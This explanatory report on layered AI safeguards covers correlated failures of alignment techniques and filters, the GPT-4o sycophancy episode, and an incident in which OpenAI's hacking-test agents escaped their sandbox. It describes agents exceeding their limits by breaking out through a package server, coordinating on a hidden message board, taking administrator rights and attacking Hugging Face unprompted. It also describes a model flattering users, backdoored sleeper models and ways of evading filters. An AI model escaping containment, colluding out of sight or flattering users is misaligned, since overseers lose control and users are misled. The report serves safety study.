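The implication that representation engineering isn't prone to dangerous generalisation is probably a slip, because Dung and Mai later say in the same discussion that all but one of the techniques are. If it weren't, it would share no failure mode with debate. The mismatches over iterated amplification and Scientist AI don't affect what representation engineering and debate share, or the five failure modes shared by the cheap techniques, but they weaken the case for iterated amplification. Dung and Mai recommend it, along with Scientist AI, for having the fewest failure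 modes. It has two in the table, the same number as representation engineering, but four if the text is right.

The best experimental support for their general worry comes from a study they cite by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained language models to misbehave only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. The researchers could not reliably remove this flaw with human feedback, further training on good examples or adversarial training (which exposes a model to inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour), even in combination. The experiment shows that three standard techniques can fail to remove the same flaw, but not how often such flaws arise, because the researchers planted this one deliberately.

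### Still a row of barriers

Dung and Mai introduce their method with the Swiss cheese model and illustrate it with three similar pictures. In each, several failure modes follow separate paths through a row of alignment layers. Most paths get through when the layers have the same holes, one gets through when the layers are strongly correlated, and none get through when their flaws are different enough. This is better than Reason's 2000 drawing, which had a single arrow and did not show whether the holes had a common cause.

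These drawings still show the techniques as separate barriers and don't show one changing another. That is a large omission for alignment training, because several of the techniques alter the same model in sequence. One technique can make the next work better or worse, or provide no benefit if the two are incompatible.

Dung and Mai worry that combining representation engineering with training may teach a model to deceive more skilfully instead of making it honest. They record this as a cross in the row for representation engineering, but a model that lied better would also be harder to correct with human feedback and harder to expose in a debate. Unlike an ordinary hole, which lets a hazard through one slice, this flaw would also weaken other slices.

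They briefly discuss whether the techniques are compatible. The three cheap ones and representation engineering fit easily into the usual way of building language models. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a system acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, and Scientist AI needs new designs and training methods. So, apart from representation engineering, the techniques that are easiest to combine are the ones that share the most failures.

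The study also treats the failure modes as conditions that either occur or don't. A deceptive model could be more like the attackers in Bunn's security exercises. Two techniques with few failure modes in common would then offer less protection than the table suggests, because the model could wait for a situation in which both were weak, or try to create one. Varied techniques are still harder to defeat, since the model must deceive a judge and hide the evidence inside itself at the same time, but the table can't be used to estimate how much harder because it was designed for accidental failures.

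### What they recommend, and what has happened since

Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training carries a high risk, and that developers should be more cautious the more their techniques overlap. This is their best-supported conclusion, because it would hold even if any one rating changed. They also recommend more research on how models generalise from alignment training, because six of the seven techniques are prone to going wrong there, and this advice is almost as well supported.

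Their other proposals depend on their ratings of particular techniques. They want leading AI companies to find out whether debate can become part of ordinary training, perhaps in small amounts, with representation engineering as a further layer. They favor publicly funded projects for Scientist AI and iterated amplification, because a private company that accepted such a high safety tax would risk falling behind its competitors. They prefer Scientist AI of the two, since it doesn't depend on people to label data and has no obvious limit on its performance. They think political action could make developers more willing to accept a safety tax and could influence how AI develops.

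They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve. If models began to resist being shut down, for example, a developer could switch to a kind of training designed to prevent that. A reserve method doesn't have to be compatible with the current ones, because it replaces them. But it must be ready in time, and someone has to notice that the current methods are failing.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training with debate made AI feedback less vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model earns high ratings without doing what the raters wanted. A table with a separate row for each technique can't show this kind of helpful interaction. The result also suggests that debate can work alongside at least one of the inexpensive techniques. But the study left the effect on deception to future work, so it doesn't settle the most important tick in debate's row. It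 also left open whether the method works on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, where good supervision would be most valuable.

It has become harder to settle whether debate is affordable. Dung and Mai thought it might be if AI judges replaced human ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared the two, using a method that controlled for judges who already knew the answers. Debate made the human judges more accurate, but in most settings the weaker AI models showed no comparable improvement, and in some they became less accurate. Developers may therefore have to pay for human judges to make debate work.

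*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a more formal argument for Scientist AI. It describes a system that learns to estimate how probable statements are and is never rewarded in training for its predictions' effects on the world. Under certain assumptions, the paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, which would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The assumptions include that such patterns are rare at the start of training and that training does not directly reward them.

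This supports the tick under early deception, but the proof doesn't prevent someone from building the predictor into a larger system that does pursue goals, which is partly why Scientist AI is in doubt under capability growth. The proof also doesn't make the system cheaper or more capable, so the cross under safety tax remains. Dung and Mai had already noted that a mathematical guarantee of safety can be too narrow to rule out some catastrophes.

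They also asked researchers who describe a new safety technique's limitations to say which other techniques share them, and called for experiments to test whether the techniques fail together.

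## Whether safeguards built from language models make the same mistakes

Dung and Mai had to rely on arguments to judge whether alignment techniques would fail together. Developers already use language models to check other language models, so researchers can count how often the models make the same mistakes.

### Three layers around one model

A common arrangement has three layers: a filter that screens each request, a model trained to refuse harmful ones, and a second filter that checks the answer before the user sees it. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic protects a Claude model this way and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have announced similar plans. The filters can be separate from the model. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of an OpenAI model with its biology filters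 switched off.

The filters are often language models too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, for the task. It guards Claude Opus 4, a larger Anthropic model.

Any layer can block an answer, so harm requires all three to fail, but the layers' false alarms also add up. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports a test on 250 harmless requests, some of which could look harmful. The model alone refused 3 of them, and 27 were refused when a filter called Jev screened the requests first.

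The layers probably have holes in the same places, because developers train their models on much of the same text. If a filter and a model both learned from that text that a dangerous chemical is a harmless fertiliser, the filter will pass a question about it and the model will answer. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that models from different companies can also share design choices and evaluation methods. Two companies that use the same tests will probably overlook the same faults.

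### How often models are wrong in the same way

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so that two good models wouldn't seem alike just because both were often right. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

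Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, included the questions that models got right and corrected for chance with a formula:

**score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would agree on about 81.3%, mostly because both were right. If they actually agree on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.52. Independent models score 0 and identical ones score 1. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that are both nearly undecided don't count as opposites.

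Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' answers. The graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This is worrying because a language model that filters answers also has to judge text that another model wrote.

Both corrections assume that all the wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If one is more plausible than the rest, even unrelated models will tend to choose it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) corrected for one bias that makes some options more likely to be chosen, a preference for certain positions. GPT-4.1 still shared more wrong answers than expected with two of three Claude models, but the comparison covered only 46 questions.

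Two filters may let the same dangerous request through because they share training or because the request would fool almost any model. The filters fail together either way, but the remedy depends on the reason. A filter from another company may help in the first case, but not in the second.

### Better models, more similar mistakes

Both studies found that models' errors overlap more as the models become more capable. In Kim and colleagues' data, more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for models that came from the same company or had similar designs. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Overlap scores rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the increase.

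Those models are now old, but newer evidence points the same way. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared which sentences models and people picked out of documents, so it measured shared choices rather than shared mistakes. Agreement beyond chance averaged 0.164 between leading models and 0.040 between people. The smallest models agreed with each other about as much as people did.

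More similar mistakes don't necessarily mean more joint failures. If two models each fail with probability p, and their failures have correlation r, both fail with probability

**p² + r × p × (1 − p)**

In an invented example, two models that each fail 30% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3 between their failures, fail together 15.3% of the time. Two better models that each fail 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, fail together 5.5% of the time. The better pair is safer, but its safety is easier to overestimate. Someone who assumed independent failures would expect the weaker pair to fail together 9% of the time, more than half the true rate, but the better pair only 1% of the time, less than a fifth of the true rate.

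### Votes and vetoes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched what most of 100 people had said. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which a standard formula treats as equivalent to having about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

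Majority voting can also reject correct answers that some members of a group gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Safeguards have an advantage over Kohli's panel here because any one of them can exercise a veto without needing a majority.

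The reliability of a veto depends on how often every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), whereas a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. Testing filters in pairs could therefore miss much of the risk, as in the invented example of three checks in which any two are independent. However, 17 problems is a small number, and errors in the answer key could account for some of them.

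### What seven safeguards added

Failing the same exam questions is only indirect evidence that models would miss the same dangerous requests. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured the overlap between safeguards directly. They tested seven safeguards on an older open model and recorded which of 100 harmful behaviours an automated attacker could still obtain against each. The correlations between safeguards' failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding pairs that included a separate guard model.

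Even with no safeguard, two runs of the same attack had a correlation of 0.62, because some harmful answers were easier to get from the model. Allowing for this removed 71% of the seemingly serious overlap between the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no pair of safeguards that clearly shared more failures than two unprotected runs did. The safeguards were still not independent, but replacing one filter with another might help less than training the model to refuse the requests it answers most readily.

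The guard model provided nearly all the protection in this system of seven safeguards. It cut the attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. Against another kind of attacker, the success rate with the guard model was 19%. The other safeguards also added false alarms. Together, the seven refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% predicted from tests of the separate layers.

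### Accidents and attackers

An attacker can study each layer, choose which weaknesses to target and try again, while someone who makes a harmful request by accident gets through only by chance. Suppose a set of layers lets through one harmful request in 10,000. A single request will almost certainly fail, but 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts.

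Average failure rates can mislead. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, and found that it blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none that the attacker had adapted.

The blog post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) argues for building one strong layer instead of several weak ones. Five filters that each miss 20% of harmful requests at random would together miss about one in 3,000, which is better than a single filter that misses one in 100. But an attacker skilled enough to get past filters of the weaker kind can get past all five, and may still fail against the strong one.

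McKenzie and colleagues found that layers which had stopped ordinary attacks failed far more often against an attacker who targeted them one at a time. Anthropic replaced separate filters for requests and answers with a single filter that read both together, and testers then found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt.

OscarD also gives the main reply, that a layer too weak to stop an attacker can still delay the attack, make it harder and alert the defenders. Another commenter objects that safety engineers don't add barriers as an excuse to make each one weaker. That is true of good engineering, but OscarD answers that a limited budget forces a choice between adding layers and strengthening them.

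In Anthropic's tests of the older pair of filters, testers submitted about 53,000 queries for each serious weakness they found. A company that watches for repeated suspicious requests would have many chances to notice such an effort, unless the attacker spread it over many accounts or practised on a copy of the filter elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the models used as filters separate from publicly available ones. They also advise companies not to reveal which layer blocked a request.

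Layers can delay and detect attacks without being independent, so much of the evidence on shared mistakes doesn't undermine this reply. But someone has to read the alerts and act on them in time. A useful test therefore has to cover the whole system, like the mock attacks on nuclear sites that Bunn wanted. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes teams of experts who try to get past all of the company's defences end to end.

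### Different model families

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) advises developers not to use a model to guard itself. This is sensible, since a request that gets past a model may well get past a copy of it. There is less evidence that a filter from another company would help much.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested whether pairs of models from different families were less likely to accept the same false statements. They used two kinds of probe to read the judgements of fifteen models from five families. The table compares their results with those of Chen and Kohli, who used the models' written answers.

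| Study | Error correlation within a family | Error correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, simpler probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, other probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Mixing model families lowered the correlation between errors every time, but only slightly. In each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs.

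The effect on joint failures was smaller still. With the simpler probe, two models from the same family both accepted a false statement 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. With the other probe, the rate was slightly higher for models from different families. Improving accuracy usually reduces joint failures more than lowering the correlation does. If two models each fail 10% of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint failures from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both failure rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces them to 2.0%.

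Individual pairs differed much more than these averages, with joint failures ranging from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring particular pairs makes more sense than choosing by company name. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to do this without an answer key. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' answers compressed together, since similar texts take less space to store jointly. Models that wrote less alike also shared fewer wrong answers on ten sets of test questions, after a correction for how often other models chose the same wrong answer. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, and it was measured on exam questions rather than on filters facing an attacker.

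### Different information and different mechanisms

Layers can also differ in the input they receive. Anthropic's combined filter could assess an answer together with the request, which helps when neither looks dangerous alone. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in it, compared with 13 in the older pair of filters, but with so few weaknesses the difference in rates is uncertain. The new filter was also a larger model than the old answer filter, which may explain part of the improvement.

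Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe inside the guarded model with an external filter. The two seemed to pick up different signs of harm and worked better together than either did alone. Gorbett and colleagues had less encouraging results with probes. Using probes instead of written answers lowered the rate at which two models accepted the same false statement from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers. The two studies' results are compatible because Gorbett and colleagues compared probes in two different models, while Cunningham and colleagues paired a probe with a different kind of detector.

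Developers can also apply safeguards at different stages. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes removing dangerous material from a model's training data so that the model has less harmful knowledge to reveal. The researchers then added circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the model's internal activity when it begins to produce harmful content. The combination resisted some attacks better than filtering alone, but was little or no better against people who tampered with the model.

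Safeguards that sound different may work in similar ways. Developers proposed adding unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, to refusal training. Goel and colleagues cite later research that found the two had similar effects on a model's behaviour.

### Checks that don't use AI

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends fixed rules wherever a developer can state a safety requirement outside the model. Examples include limited permissions, lists of approved network addresses, caps on transactions, and human approval for irreversible actions. A model without permission to delete a database can't delete it, however persuasive the request. Similarly, the ready-safe switch at Goldsboro needed a signal that the crash did not supply. OpenAI uses some controls of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, including isolation and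 access controls, alongside alignment training and monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The case for these checks is based on how they work rather than on measurements of how much their mistakes overlap with those of language models. A check can also work differently from a language model and still be ineffective. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards, a simple statistical test of the text that used no AI model, blocked none of the harmful requests. Permissions are of little use when the answer itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a poison.

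Human reviewers can judge such answers, and their mistakes seem more varied. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth between four and six independent judges. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three AI models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among people. These figures compare people with people and models with models, so they don't show how often a reviewer and a filter would miss the same dangerous answer. A reviewer who sees only answers the filters have passed may also come to trust the filters and read less carefully, as Leveson stopped checking her fuel gauge.

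## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: harm from changes that each looked safe

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, even though some of its human testers had doubts. It did so because automated tests had found little wrong and users in a trial had liked the new version. Within days OpenAI withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them when it should have corrected them.

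OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), on 29 April and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. In the second, it admitted that it had no test for sycophancy. It also suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial had together caused the problem. The missing test is easy to describe as a hole in a layer of safeguards, but the combined effect of the changes is harder to fit into the Swiss cheese model.

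### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Goldman (2025) quotes part of the new wording in *Fortune*: "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday 28 April the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

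Some of the flattery was merely silly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, that when a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". But OpenAI wrote that the model had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

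Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how much harm this update did, because it was in use for less than a week and people were already worried about ChatGPT. The late March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, so withdrawing the April update removed only the latest increase in sycophancy.

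### What each stage of the review reported

OpenAI described four kinds of check that a new version normally goes through:

| Stage | What it examines | What it reported about this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on prepared tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality | Results "generally looked good" |
| Expert testing | How the model behaves when experienced staff talk to it | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
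| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether the model helps malicious users, but also its answers on subjects such as suicide | OpenAI mentions no failure |
| Trials with users | Ratings, preferences and usage when a small number of people try the new version | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI runs further tests for severe risks, and has internal and external testers attack the system, when a model may be especially capable or a product introduces new risks. OpenAI had expected this update to be "fairly subtle".

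Most of the four stages offered little protection against sycophancy, so they did not amount to four layers. The safety evaluations mainly tested for other harms, and the trial measured whether people liked the model. Only the expert testers noticed that something was wrong, and they had no veto. OpenAI had to choose between their subjective doubts and the good results from the other stages. It launched the update because the trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

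Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found the model off because it was too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without entering it in the formal test results. Still, overruling a correct diagnosis is worse than overruling a vague feeling. Internal records might settle the question. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and other subjects.

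### How the changes may have tipped the balance

When OpenAI trains a model on feedback, it combines several reward signals, which are scores for the model's answers. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it, so the model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

The April update included changes to how feedback was used, to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and to how recent the data was. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

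Suppose, as an invented example, that the existing rewards score an honest answer 2 points higher than a flattering one, and that each of three changes adds 0.8 points to the flattering answer. The honest answer still leads by 1.2 points with any one change, so testing the changes separately would not reveal a problem. It leads by 0.4 points with any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.4 points, and training begins to favour it.

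The effects in this example add up without any change strengthening another, and together they overcome a check that could withstand any two of them. A test that recorded only the winning answer would not reveal the danger, but one that recorded the answer's lead would show it shrinking after the first change. Rasmussen wanted managers to have this kind of indicator of their remaining safety margin.

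Later research supports parts of OpenAI's explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human judgements about chatbot answers. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, preferred the more agreeable of two answers 8.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was only 1.5 points in a dataset designed to capture diverse values. When a user had made an invalid claim about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in the other dataset. The Chatbot Arena votes are probably the closest of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs-up data, because ordinary users cast them on answers they had asked for.

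Even a weak preference for agreement can matter if training selects for it strongly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this problem, including the practice of generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. Generating more answers selects more strongly for whatever raises the reward.

OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. But they studied each source of agreement separately, so their results don't show whether OpenAI's changes were harmful only in combination.

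A simpler explanation is that one change caused the problem. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found one "culprit", giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. If that change alone would have caused the problem, the others hardly mattered.

OpenAI could test this by training a version with each combination of the changes. Three changes would require eight versions, including one with none of them. If the version with only the new feedback signal flattered people as much as the full update did, the simpler explanation would be right. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports such a comparison.

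### A failed layer or a harmful combination

A layer fails if it doesn't do the job its designers gave it, as when an alarm stays silent during a fire. In a harmful combination, every part does its job but the parts cause harm together. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* calls accidents of the first kind "component failure accidents" and those of the second kind "component interaction accidents".

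Under the Swiss cheese model, the update got through because holes in several layers lined up. The offline evaluations did not measure sycophancy, the safety evaluations focused on other harms, the trial measured approval, and the people deciding on the launch overruled the testers. The missing sycophancy evaluation was a latent condition. OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was working on such tests but had not made them part of its release process.

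This is a good explanation of why OpenAI released the model, but not of why the model had become more sycophantic. On the interaction reading, the harm came from the balance between reward signals. The thumbs-up signal accurately recorded what users liked, and the main signal still discouraged flattery but no longer had enough influence to prevent it.

The interaction reading also reveals a problem in the review, because OpenAI had added users' approval to the model's training and also used it to judge the trial. A model that learned to flatter people would therefore tend to do better in the trial. The good result then weakened another check by helping to outweigh the expert testers' concerns.

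Whether every part did its job depends on how one defines the job, however. The thumbs-up signal worked if it was supposed to record what users liked, but it was faulty from the start if it was supposed to identify good answers, because people sometimes like bad ones. An analyst can make almost any accident look like a harmful combination of working parts by defining each part's job narrowly enough.

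The interaction reading also can't explain the release without the cheese reading. OpenAI tested adjustments separately and then evaluated the combined model, which is the obvious precaution against a harmful combination, but none of those evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy.

### Whether any finding could rule out the cheese reading

No finding about this episode could rule out a Swiss cheese explanation, and Reason and his co-authors conceded the same about the model in general. If OpenAI had tested the update for sycophancy and it had passed, a defender of the model could say that the test had a hole. Even proof that each change was harmless on its own would not rule out the explanation, because the lack of a test for that combination could also count as a hole.

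A narrower claim is that an ordinary sycophancy test would have revealed the problem. OpenAI could check this by running a test that existed before April 2025 on the withdrawn version and its predecessor. If the two scored about the same, adding that test would not have helped. A large difference would support the claim, but managers who had overruled their testers might also have dismissed a poor score because users liked the model so much.

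### What OpenAI changed

Under the Swiss cheese reading, the remedy is to add a sycophancy test and let a bad result stop a launch. The interaction reading calls for checking how each new reward affects the influence of the old ones, and for judging a model by something other than the approval it was trained to win. Analysts can look for such problems before an accident with STPA, the hazard analysis method based on Leveson's STAMP.

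OpenAI's promises and later actions drew on both:

| What OpenAI promised or did | Which reading supports it |
|---|---|
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | Cheese, because it supplies a missing layer |
| Let concerns about behaviour block a launch even if trials go well | Both, because it closes a hole and stops one check from overriding another |
| Invite some users to test certain versions before launch | Cheese, because it adds a layer |
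| Give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction | Interaction, because it changes the balance of the training |
| Reward a later model, GPT-5, for being less sycophantic | Interaction, because it strengthens the pressure against flattery |

On 2 May, OpenAI listed six improvements to its process, all of which concerned testing, approval or communication rather than how it combined reward signals. It had announced the change to long-term satisfaction in an earlier, shorter account, where it also promised to refine its training techniques. It gave no details of how it would measure long-term satisfaction, which is harder than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

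The most direct change to training came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward. On an offline test where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

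These are large improvements, but they need an independent check. If OpenAI graded the results the same way it scored the training, the model could have learned to avoid only the flattery that the grader could detect. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, warned Goldman of a similar problem, that a model might learn "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

Another of OpenAI's remedies might increase sycophancy. In its first account, the company promised to let users choose among several personalities, and by late 2025 they could pick one called "friendly". *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) trained models on answers rewritten to sound warmer, with instructions to keep every fact. The models still became less reliable and more sycophantic. Choosing a personality from a menu is different from retraining a model, so the effect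 may be smaller, but a company that offers a friendlier personality should test whether it is also less honest.

OpenAI had also promised to block launches over warning signs even when trials with users looked good. A launch in August 2026 shows how hard that promise is to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that, in simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of an updated model's messages complied with the safety policy, down from 96.7% for its predecessor. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that trials with users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

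As in April 2025, a trial with users outweighed a pre-launch warning. But this trial looked for harmful responses, which makes it much better evidence than a trial of whether people like a model. It could still have missed an increase in them if conversations about self-harm were rare among participants.

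## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to do so. By the time OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, Hugging Face had shut them out and announced the intrusion. The review of the GPT-4o update had lacked a test for the problem that occurred, but in this case several layers of safeguards were in place, and the agents escaped through one of them.

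OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the fullest account, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises it. On the same day, two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, both of which study AI risks, published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### The layers around the test

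The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified weakness in software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI uses the test to find the upper limit of a model's hacking ability before deciding what safeguards the model needs. METR estimated that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

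| Layer | What OpenAI intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Each agent works in a sandbox, separate from other agents and from OpenAI's other systems | Agents exchanged messages through a shared server |
| Network limits | Agents cannot contact the public internet directly | Agents found an indirect route |
| Package server | Agents get the software they need from an internal store | It became the message channel and the indirect route |
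| Monitoring | Security tools alert staff to suspicious activity | Staff received alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |
| Alignment training | Models stay within the limits of their task | Some agents refused to join the attack, but about 700 took part |

The package server ran Artifactory, a commercial product that OpenAI hosted itself. Without the server, each sandbox would have needed its own connection to public software sites.

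OpenAI ran this test without several of the safeguards that protect its public models. It turned off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, because they would have prevented the models from attempting the tasks. It also left out the standing instructions to stay within bounds that it gives public models, and auto-review, a system in which a second model checks risky actions before they run. It did not apply its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI already used these monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work.

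Measuring an agent's maximum ability is a good reason to turn off the classifiers, but it doesn't explain the missing monitors. A monitor that only reads the agent's reasoning and alerts staff wouldn't necessarily lower the agent's score. With so many other layers absent, the test depended heavily on containment.

### Warnings from May to early July

The trouble began during training on 8 May, when an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach because its environment had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying, and attempted to get out of its environment through the package server. It failed, but left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file it needed left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and began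 writing their own.

By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through the package server, partly by using information from the notes. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using this message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the server. A security tool alerted staff the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and recognised that agents were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network. The alarm had worked, but control failed because the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

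The agents' heavy use crashed the server on 4 July. Staff who investigated the next day found unauthorised accounts and changes, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July, OpenAI had stopped giving new workloads the credential that many of them had shared, blocked the routes it knew about, and reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's maker. The replacement server started empty, so the message board was gone. But the leaders of the response did not know that the board had existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

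### Out through the same server

The new restrictions held for a few hours. The earliest runs that METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents reached an outside website six minutes after midnight, according to OpenAI's timeline. Agents had a new message board later that day. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, many with enough computing budget to run for days.

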